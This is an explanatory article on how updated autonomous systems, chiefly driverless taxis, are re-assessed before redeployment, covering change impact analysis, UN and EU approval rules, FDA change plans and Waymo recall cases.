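# Safety assessment and testing before an updated autonomous system is redeployed

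## Why an updated system has to be assessed again

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Before such a system goes into use, its developer gathers evidence that it is safe enough, and in many countries an authority examines that evidence. The developer then keeps changing the system while it is in service. Re-assessment means finding out which parts of the old evidence still hold after a change and replacing those that do not.

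Among autonomous systems, driverless cars have the most settled vocabulary. The *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. Such a system usually works only inside an operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which it is approved. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), the driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta are Level 4, meaning they need no human driver within their limits, and nobody has yet deployed Level 5. Updates matter especially at Level 4 because no driver is ready to correct a mistake that an update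 introduces.

### What counts as an update

An update is any change to a deployed system's code, trained model, settings, hardware or permitted conditions of use. A release is one identified version of the system, offered for deployment as a whole. It often includes several updates.

The most familiar kind of update is a change to code, in which a programmer rewrites an instruction, such as how long the car waits at a junction. But much of a modern autonomous system consists of neural networks rather than hand-written code. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights fitted to examples, and engineers change it by training it again on different or additional data. An update may also change settings, such as speed limits, alarm thresholds and maps, or hardware, for instance by adding a new camera or moving the old one. An operator may also widen the operating domain, for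 instance by sending cars onto freeways or out in snow.

The operating domain can also shrink. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into the water. The same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of times and places with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restrictions covered 3,791 vehicles while engineers worked on a final remedy.

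A survey of robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), gives a longer list of changes that can undermine a safety claim, including a recalibrated sensor, a new cloud service, a new group of users and the discovery of a hazard that nobody had considered. Discovering a hazard changes only what people know about the system.

### How a small change spreads

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known problems around school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus was blocking it. The feature then moved the car forward, past flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall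 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. Nobody was hit, though police issued 12 citations.

A test plan that covered only the prediction software could easily have missed this. The new predictions may well have been better overall, but the harm came from a feature that nobody had edited, so nobody had an obvious reason to retest it.

Learned components make such effects harder to trace. A programmer who edits a line of code can look up which other parts of the program use it. Retraining changes many weights at once, and the weights that help a network recognise a traffic cone also help it recognise other things. Other parts of the system may also depend on details of the network's output that no specification mentions.

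Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured an extreme case in a driving simulator. Their system had a perception model, which turns camera and laser-scanner data into a set of numbers, and a driving policy, which uses those numbers to choose an action. They trained a second perception model with the same design and data, changing only the random values from which training starts, and connected it to the old policy. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 98.58 to 34.91, and the share of the route completed fell from 100% to about 54%. When the new perception model also used a different arrangement of sensors, the score was 15.31.

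Yet the replacement model labelled the road scene about as well as the original. Tested with its own decoder, it had an overlap score of 0.586, against 0.593 for the original. It had learned to represent the same scene with different numbers, which the old policy could not use. Retraining the policy brought the driving score back to 99.12, and adding a small conversion layer between the two models brought it to 98.51.

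The experiment by Li and colleagues covered one manoeuvre, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, and tested a design that is particularly sensitive to this kind of mismatch. A car whose components exchange explicit lists of objects should lose less performance. A drop as large as the one they measured would also show up on the first test drive. The school-bus fault is more worrying for an assessor, because the cars drove normally until they met one fairly rare situation.

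Old test results therefore do not transfer automatically, because they describe a combination of parts that no longer exists. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the general point that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a better average score is not a sufficient reason to deploy an update. The average can rise while the system gets worse at handling a rare and dangerous situation. Engineers call it a regression when a new version does worse at something the old version did correctly. An old braking test, for example, is still good evidence if the update changes neither the brakes nor the software that commands them, but somebody has to establish that it changes neither.

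### Retraining and learning in use

A developer who retrains a model collects data, trains on its own computers, freezes the weights, tests the result and sends identical copies to the fleet. In continuous learning, the model instead keeps training in small steps while the system operates.

Road vehicle practice excludes the second method for safety functions. According to a document from the United Nations vehicle forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, retraining produces a new system version. That version needs new verification that it meets its specification, new validation that it is fit for its intended use, and a new assessment. It then reaches the cars as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates. Earlier UN guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI updates should not significantly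 modify certified functions unless certification resumes, but the meaning of "significantly" is left to be settled in law.

A system with fixed weights stays as it was when the assessor tested it. Two cars that learn in use may leave the depot identical and differ within a week, and their test results then describe an earlier state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that adaptation in the field may improve performance while weakening limits that earlier tests had confirmed. Robots outside road traffic have no equivalent of UN Regulation No. 156, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes as a precedent for them and not a law that applies automatically.

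### The safety case and the four roles

The evidence for a release is usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a particular release poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of one city at up to 45 mph. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the cars detect pedestrians, that they stop safely when a sensor fails, and that the operator notices when something goes wrong. Each narrower claim is supported by simulation results, track tests, road data or design analyses, along with the assumptions behind them.

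*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the top claim of a safety case name the system version, model version and operating domain, and that the case state which changes require renewed validation. Strictly read, such a claim no longer applies once the version changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says the safety argument should remain valid at all times after deployment. To meet this standard, the developer would have to revise the argument before releasing an update and whenever field data contradict it.

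Four parties handle this evidence. The developer builds and changes the system, and normally writes the safety case. The operator runs the system, decides where and when to use it, and is the first to see how it behaves in service. An independent assessor examines the evidence and may run its own tests. Where vehicles need official approval, the assessor is often a technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated to test for the authority. The regulator sets the rules, grants or withdraws permission where the law provides for it, and investigates failures.

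One company can hold more than one role. Waymo both develops its driving system and owns every car in the recalls described here, so it could change the whole fleet without anyone else's consent. Its own Field Safety Committee decided to correct the school-bus fault, and its Safety Board decided on the recall. A city bus company that buys driverless shuttles is in a weaker position, because it answers to its passengers for each new release but depends on the developer to learn what has changed.

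### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before any vehicle of that design goes on sale. EU rules on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, require the manufacturer to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users throughout its lifetime. The rules also set criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results.

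In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards, which cover a relatively small part of a vehicle. The federal government does no type approval, according to NHTSA. The test procedures in those standards apply to NHTSA's own compliance testing (NHTSA, 2020). If a defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. A software recall seldom requires a visit to a garage. For example, every affected Waymo car already had the school-bus correction by 17 November 2025, about two weeks before the company decided to conduct the recall.

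The Congressional Research Service found no standardised way to evaluate the safety of driving systems at Levels 2 to 4, so NHTSA, the US regulator, has no agreed test to run on them. This matters for an argument made by the American Automotive Policy Council, which speaks for US carmakers. The council has described type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the American system as "trust-but verify". It argues that many carmakers find the American system stricter, because NHTSA can take any new car from a dealer's lot, test it, and impose heavy fines if it fails. The argument is weaker for driving software than for brakes or airbags, which have a standard test.

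The two models are moving closer together. In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum approved global rules that require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after deployment. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

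The rules come as two instruments. The first, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that grant approvals. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July gave them until the end of January 2027 to object. The second is a global technical regulation, which also covers countries without type approval. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets out that this regulation includes a duty to submit a valid safety case and that each country decides how to bring it into national law. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative described both texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)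 reports that the US government is working on its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

Whoever approves an update faces the same difficulty. Slow re-approval leaves known faults on the road, and fast re-approval lets new ones in.

The school-bus case shows the risks of both releasing an update without outside approval and delaying a repair to obtain it. Waymo's August 2025 release contained a fault that the pre-release checks missed. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release, and the correction reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Even with this hurried repair, some cars had the fault for eight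 weeks after the first incident. An outside approval step might have caught the fault in August, but requiring the same step for the repair in November would have left the fault in the cars longer.

An operator can sometimes avoid the choice by keeping its cars away from the conditions in which the fault appears. In April 2026 several Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The restriction gave the engineers several weeks but reduced the service Waymo could offer.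 It worked because freeways are easy to avoid, and it would not work for a weakness in recognising pedestrians.

In an invented example, an operator runs 500 driverless cars that together drive 1 million miles a week. The current release, version A, has driven 40 million miles in 40 weeks with 40 serious incidents, or one per million miles. The developer now offers version B, which has a retrained object detector (the network that finds and labels vehicles, people and cones in the sensor data) and changes how the cars behave at road works.

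Suppose that a quarter of version A's incidents happened at road works and that version B would prevent all of them. Every four weeks of delay would then allow about one serious incident that version B would have prevented. Suppose instead that the new detector has an unnoticed weakness that doubles the overall rate. Every four weeks of service would then add about four serious incidents. The operator does not know beforehand which case it faces, and it can demonstrate the improvement far more easily than it can rule out the weakness. To demonstrate the improvement, engineers can build road works on a test track and watch version B drive through them. The weakness is harder to rule out because the detector runs on every mile the fleet drives, and none of version A's 40 million miles tested the new detector.

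## Deciding how much re-assessment an update needs

No operator can drive another 40 million miles before every release, so engineers have to decide which evidence from version A still holds for version B and which tests to repeat. They do this by change impact analysis, which means working out which functions, safety requirements and pieces of evidence an update affects. The analysis determines how much testing the update needs, and often whether the developer must ask an authority for permission.

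### From a change to a level of re-assessment

The analysis starts with a list for the release in service and another for the proposed release. Each list gives the code version, the weights of every trained model, the settings, maps, sensor calibration, hardware part numbers and operating domain. It also includes software outside the vehicle, such as the program that remote staff use to advise a stuck car. The difference between the two lists is the update. Engineers compare files by checksums or hash values, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Glama's *UN R156*, an unofficial copy of the UN regulation on vehicle software updates, uses the term "integrity validation data" for such codes.

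This comparison is needed even when there are release notes, because release notes describe only what the programmers meant to change. The comparison also reveals other changes, such as a code library that a supplier replaced without telling anyone. Approval tests need the same precision. Wording for UN vehicle regulations, reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, requires enough information for the technical service to identify all the hardware and software that influence performance. This information goes into the test report so later readers know exactly which system passed.

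Next, engineers trace what the changed items can affect. If a component's output changes, every component that reads this output may behave differently, and so may the components further along. For example, Waymo's August 2025 change to its prediction software can affect the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses, and through it the decision to move off. Components can also affect each other by sharing a computer. If version B's new detector takes 40 milliseconds longer to process each camera image, a car at 45 mph travels about 0.8 metres in that extra time. It therefore needs that much more room to stop for a pedestrian, even though its brakes are unchanged.

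Such a trace is too broad to help much with an object detector, because nearly everything the car does depends on the detector. Engineers can narrow it by replaying recorded drives through both versions and listing the moments when their decisions differ. But recordings made in the school holidays contain few stopped school buses, and would probably have shown nothing wrong with Waymo's release. A cautious analyst therefore excludes a function from re-assessment only if the recordings contain many situations that exercise it and the two versions behave alike in them.

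The analyst then checks whether each piece of the old evidence depended on anything that has changed. For version B, the track tests of braking force still hold, but the measurements of how often the detector misses a pedestrian don't, because they describe the old detector. Simulation results may still be partly valid. Many simulators skip the detector and give the planning software the exact position of every object, so their results still show how the planning software behaves away from road works, where its code is unchanged. But the safety case probably combined these results with an assumption about how often the detector makes mistakes, and somebody has to check that assumption again.

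Finally, the analyst assigns a level of re-assessment. No single scale applies across all the fields that use autonomous systems, but four levels cover most situations:

- **Record only:** the update cannot reach any safety function, and the developer writes down why.
- **Targeted:** the update affects a few known functions, and the developer tests those functions and their neighbours again.
- **System-wide:** the update affects something on which most functions depend, so the developer repeats the whole set of safety tests and revises the safety case throughout.
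- **Full:** the update changes what the system is for, where it works or which hazards it meets, so the developer must also look for new hazards and write new requirements.

A release needs the highest level of re-assessment that any of its parts needs. If the analyst cannot tell whether an update affects a function, the higher level applies, because an unnecessary test usually does less harm than a missed fault.

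### Five updates sorted

The table applies this scale to five updates that the operator of the 500 cars might receive.

| Update | Old evidence that no longer holds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for the greeting on the passenger screen | None, if the screen runs on a separate computer | Record only |
| A map change that keeps cars off roads likely to flood | Tests of route planning near the closed roads | Targeted |
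| Version B: retrained detector and new behaviour at road works | All detector tests, all road-works tests, and assumptions about detector errors | System-wide |
| A new camera in a slightly different position | All tests that used the old camera's images, including the detector's | System-wide |
| Permission to drive in snow, with no change to the software | The claim that the cars meet only the conditions already studied | Full |

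The number of lines of code changed is a poor guide to an update's level. Allowing the cars to drive in snow may change only one setting, but it exposes them to hidden lane markings, longer stopping distances and people walking in the road because the pavement is blocked. The map change may alter thousands of entries, but it mostly removes risk. It still needs a few tests, because a car already on a newly closed road must be able to leave it, and the diverted cars may all end up on one narrow street.

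Hardware belongs in the analysis because any detector trained on images from one camera position may do worse with images from another, even if its design is less sensitive to new sensor arrangements than the one Li and colleagues tested.

Version B combines two changes that need different levels of re-assessment. The new behaviour at road works is the part expected to prevent incidents, and it would need only targeted tests if released alone. The retrained detector means that the whole release needs system-wide re-assessment. The operator could therefore ask the developer for two releases, with the road-works change first, and benefit from that change while tests of the detector continue. This works only if the new behaviour does not rely on the new detector. If the developer tuned the behaviour to the way the new detector reports cones, it may work badly with the old detector, and the combination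 needs its own tests.

### What triggers outside approval for a car

How much re-assessment an update needs is an engineering judgement, but when an outside body must review the system again is a separate legal question. A developer may have to notify an authority of a harmless change to a documented value, yet may be free to release a risky change that no approval document mentions.

For road vehicles in countries that use type approval, the main rule is UN Regulation No. 156. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for planning, checking, documenting and delivering updates. An authority or its technical service audits these procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. According to an EU regulation, these requirements are needed because an update may affect how other approved systems in the vehicle work.

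Before each update, the manufacturer must establish whether it affects any type-approved system. The manufacturer checks whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If none of this applies, the manufacturer records its reasoning and sends out the update. Otherwise, it contacts the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval, with further tests if necessary, or require a new one.

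The regulation uses software identification numbers so that an inspector can tell which approval covers the software in a particular car. Each number represents all the software relevant to one approval, such as the approval for steering. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Smaller updates can leave it unchanged, so two cars with the same number may run different software. An assessor can use the number to confirm what the authority has approved, but must still ask for the full version list to know exactly what a car is running.

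Version B would probably go to the authority, because the old detector results no longer cover the vehicle. The school-bus fault is a harder test of the rule. Waymo's cars run in the United States, where Regulation 156 does not apply, but suppose a European manufacturer made a similar change to its prediction software. If its approval tests included no stopped school buses, the manufacturer could honestly conclude that the change left every test result intact. Because the trigger depends on what was examined in the first approval, an update that affects a hazard left out of that approval may not be sent to the authority.

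Rule-makers are still adapting the approval system to cars that change after sale. An action plan of November 2025, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, starts from the principle that vehicles must comply at specific times in their lives, not only when they go on the market. It proposes a numbering system for approval extensions that result from software updates. A wider proposal would add software identification numbers to 13 UN regulations, on subjects from brakes to driver assistance. Manufacturers could then obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road, and keep extending approvals for models no longer in production. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), the proposal was still under discussion in September 2026, and a revised text was due at the next session.

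Regulation 156 is also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records that the UN vehicle forum sent a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, for a vote in November 2025. The update certificate is to name the series it covers, because a manufacturer may have to change its procedures to meet the newer requirements. An operator that receives such a certificate should check the series number as well as the expiry date.

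### Draft Regulation 185 and its unsettled threshold

Regulation 156 covers the handling of updates in any vehicle that can receive them. Draft UN Regulation No. 185, which countries voted for in June 2026, covers the automated driving system itself. According to the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. It would take effect on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

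Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview written before the vote, explains that the approval authority reviews the safety case and that regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios. After an update, the authority therefore has more to examine than a list of test results. If version B undermines an assumption in the safety case, the manufacturer has to revise the case even if version B has not failed any prescribed test.

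The size of update that requires the authority to look again is less settled. In May 2026 the working group that drafted the regulation listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same question arises when cars move to a new place with unchanged software. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal from SAE, the engineering standards body, to clarify what a manufacturer must do with its safety case when the area of operation changes.

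Official guidance may arrive after the regulation takes effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the period for objections ends. The guidance will explain the requirements without adding new ones. Meanwhile, a workshop on applying the regulation in practice first met on 15 October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants may send in questions. A manufacturer planning frequent updates would do well to ask its own authority, before the first approval, which kinds of change it wants to see.

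Inside Global Tech expected the new regulation to become part of the EU's type-approval system soon after adoption. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

An operator may also run cars outside the country that approved them. In January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether a draft clause on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An operator in a receiving country may therefore have to follow an update through an authority abroad.

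Some developers supply one driving system to several carmakers, so a single update affects several vehicle types. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether an authority could approve the driving system as a separate unit. In their October 2026 paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, they expect this to avoid repeated assessments. They also warn that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would hamper change impact analysis, which needs the supplier's knowledge of what has changed in the driving system and the carmaker's knowledge of the brakes, sensors and steering it works with.

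### Approving the company or the update

The question of thresholds reflects an underlying disagreement about whether an authority should approve the company's process for making updates and trust the company with each one, or examine important updates individually.

The Netherlands proposed the first approach in October 2026. Its proposal would add an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The company would have to control its data, model development, testing, changes and in-service monitoring. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for re-approval of model updates.

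The practical case for the Dutch approach is strong. A fleet developer may retrain several models in a month, and no approval authority has the staff to repeat its work each time. A fixed test may also become outdated as models change, or lead developers to train models just to pass it. An audit of the company can show things that a test of one release cannot, such as whether engineers keep training data separate from test data.

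A British proposal of November 2025 would delete a paragraph on validating software updates from the draft regulation. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the working group had already approved new provisions on cybersecurity and software updates, drafted by the United Kingdom in October, and the old paragraph should have been removed then. The proposal is therefore not evidence that the United Kingdom wanted manufacturers to stop validating updates.

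The argument for examining individual updates is that audits have limits. A company can follow a sound procedure and still miss a connection between two components, as the school-bus fault shows. Earlier UN guidance on AI also treats each retrained model as a new system version that needs a new assessment, though an authority does not always have to carry out that assessment. Audits also depend on trust between authorities, and at a meeting in September 2025 several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' management-system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

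Germany later reported a case in which assessment and enforcement ran into problems because one authority issued the certificate and another granted the type approval. It proposed that the same authority should do both. In comments on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, and that the change would greatly affect companies that deal with several authorities. By May 2026, Germany and Britain had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the matter.

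Some manufacturers now use end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. In October 2026 Japan raised concerns, separately from the Dutch proposal, that such a model's decisions are hard to see into and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. Change impact analysis is also less useful for these systems because they have few internal connections to trace, so almost any retraining becomes a system-wide change. Supporters of individual review can argue that each update is therefore riskier, while supporters of the Dutch approach can answer that individual review would require authorities to re-approve every update.

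Dividing review by update level would address much of both arguments. An audited company could handle record-only and targeted updates alone, and the authority would examine system-wide and full ones. As summarised, the Dutch proposal doesn't make this distinction, so it would apply equally to version B's detector and to a minor adjustment. Individual review would also have to include some independent testing, because an authority that only read the developer's analysis of the school-bus release would probably have missed the same connection the developer did.

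### Changes agreed in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and affects compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

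The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system and its performance is not substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For example, the developer of a software agent that ranks job applications, a use that the Act treats as high-risk, could plan a monthly retraining on new applications, state how far the results may shift, and avoid a new assessment as long as the agent stays within those limits. Using the same agent to choose which employees to dismiss would be a change of purpose, even if no weight in the model changed. An operator that itself makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of the provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a system.

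The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should confirm which date now applies to their product. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for driverless cars to vehicle law, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

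The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed advance agreement further. For many medical devices, a manufacturer must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a plan for later changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new submission. Under FDA guidance for AI software, completed in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and checking them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

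For example, a program that finds bleeding in head scans might have a plan that allows retraining with images from new makes of scanner. The plan requires the new model to detect at least 92% of bleeds in a test set kept out of training and to meet a limit on false alarms. Under this plan, the manufacturer may release a model that detects 93% and meets the false-alarm limit, but not one that detects 91%, however good the explanation. The plan also does not allow use on children if the FDA cleared the program only for adults.

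Such a plan lets people debate an update before anyone is under pressure to release it. It works well for the scan reader because the program has one main output, which a doctor then reviews. In a driverless car, dozens of other functions depend on the detector's output, so a plan with a pass mark for the detector alone would have the same gap as a test plan that covered only Waymo's prediction software. A plan for version B would have to either include tests of the whole car or cover only changes whose effects are easy to trace, such as changes to the car's behaviour at road works.

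### Weapons and changes in the enemy

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version calls for further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. It expressly includes changes from machine learning. Whenever feasible, testers should use automated regression tools, which repeat earlier tests and look for worse results. If the weapon has a new operating state, such as a new search mode, testers must examine how it behaves in that state and may have to repeat tests of the whole system.

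The directive requires a new review by senior officials if a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Suppose a drone recognises armoured vehicles by their heat, and the enemy begins to use heated decoys. The old tests then provide little evidence of how the drone will perform, although its software has not changed.

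Civilian systems also face changes in their surroundings, as when cities introduce new road signs or pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop. A developer that starts an impact analysis only when it edits its own software will miss such changes. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed linking findings from service to corrective action and to a review of the approval under Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Evidence from the road could then reopen an approval even if the manufacturer had not released an update.

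### When small changes add up

A rule that judges each update separately can let a system change greatly without ever requiring a full assessment. Suppose a developer treats any update that slows the car's reactions by less than 20 milliseconds as minor, and five updates in a row each add 15 milliseconds. All five pass, but the total delay is 75 milliseconds, and at 45 mph the car travels 1.5 metres further before it begins to brake. It may now hit a pedestrian whom version A would have just missed.

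Small increases in the incident rate can also compound over successive updates. If each update can raise the rate by 5% without anyone noticing, the rate after n updates may reach 1.05ⁿ times its original level. After 12 updates it could be about 80% higher, although no two consecutive releases differed noticeably. This is the worst case, since some updates will improve the system. But the developer cannot assume that the gains and losses cancel out, because the gains may come in ordinary traffic and the losses in rare emergencies.

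The remedy is to compare each new release with the last one that received a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The second update in the example would already fail under the same 20-millisecond limit, because the total delay has reached 30 milliseconds. Likewise, under FDA guidance on changes to existing devices, a manufacturer that has made several small changes without a new submission must compare the newly changed device with the version the FDA last cleared.

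Measured totals miss some kinds of accumulation. One update may let the car drive closer to parked vehicles, and another may make it slower to recognise an opening door. Each is acceptable alone, but together they endanger a person getting out of a car. The developer therefore needs a list of all changes since the last full assessment, and the analyst should check whether a new update affects any of the same functions as an earlier one. If many updates overlap in this way, tracing all the combinations soon takes more work than repeating the full assessment.

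### When a large change passes as minor

The opposite failure is assigning too low a level of re-assessment to a single large change. This can happen without dishonesty. A developer may describe version B as "improved handling of road works", which is true and is the reason for the release. An assessor who works from this description would assign targeted tests, and nobody would test how well the new detector recognises pedestrians at night.

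The four steps give several chances to catch the mistake. Comparing the version lists would show that the detector's weights have changed, and replaying recorded drives would probably show different decisions in places without road works. A fixed rule that any change to a perception model's weights counts as system-wide, unless the developer demonstrates otherwise, adds further protection. The rule will sometimes lead to unnecessary tests, but it takes the decision away from a team that has a release date to meet.

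The version lists would have shown that the school-bus release changed the prediction software, but not that the change was large. Catching the danger depended on how far someone traced the effects. An assessor can test how well analysts do this by giving them the original descriptions of changes that led to past faults, without telling them what went wrong. If the analysts assign a level whose tests would not have exposed the fault, the procedure needs correction. Faults from other companies are especially useful because the developer has not already adapted its procedure to them.

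The assessor should also re-examine a random sample of the updates that the developer classed as minor, including those that caused no known trouble. If an assessor checks 40 such updates and finds no error, the true share of wrongly classed updates could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. For a developer that makes 200 minor updates a year, that would mean about 14 updates received too little re-assessment. A tighter limit requires a larger sample.

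## Setting the requirements a new version must meet

The level of re-assessment determines how much engineers test, but they must also decide what result counts as a pass. No test can directly measure whether a car is "safe enough", so engineers write safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do. Before testing begins, they set an acceptance criterion, or pass mark, for each requirement.

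Practitioners at several developers, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. One of them said that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures, so a company cannot simply adopt a competitor's criteria.

### From "safe enough" to a pass mark

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken but the system misjudges a situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use automatic emergency braking to explain its method. The hazard is that the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit by the vehicle behind.

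Engineers first need a benchmark, and the standard's example uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, calculated from national traffic statistics. If people drive 1 billion miles and have 1,000 such collisions, the rate is one per million miles. With a safety factor of two, the acceptance criterion becomes at most one false braking per 2 million miles.

The criterion still has to become a target for a particular test. If engineers test by driving, the distance they need without a single false braking is

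τ = −ln(α) / A

where A is the permitted rate and α is the accepted chance that a system at the limit passes by luck. For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the cars must drive 6 million miles without a false braking.

The choice of benchmark affects the result more than the arithmetic does, and a car that passes this one could fail another. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is strict in one respect, because many false brakings cause no collision, and lenient in another, because emergency braking cannot prevent every collision in the statistics.

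### Four yardsticks

The first yardstick, used by regulators in the United States and the EU, is the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) list the factors that count in US law, including the product's usefulness, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the feasibility of a safer design. This yardstick suits individual behaviours, such as stopping across the driveway of a fire station, for which there may be no crash statistics. But it sets no numerical threshold, and US regulators mostly apply it through recalls, after a specific defect has appeared. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives an example of what it misses. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the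 roads could become more dangerous even though no car had a defect that would justify a recall.

The second yardstick, used in the new UN rules, is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An assessor can apply it to any situation by asking what such a driver would have done. It also excludes drunk and distracted drivers, who make the human average worse. However, crash statistics do not identify careful drivers. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore arrive at different pass marks under the same rule.

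A third possibility is to require that the new version cause fewer injuries overall than human drivers do, which engineers call a positive risk balance. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles. This standard measures harm directly, and some driverless cars perform well on it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

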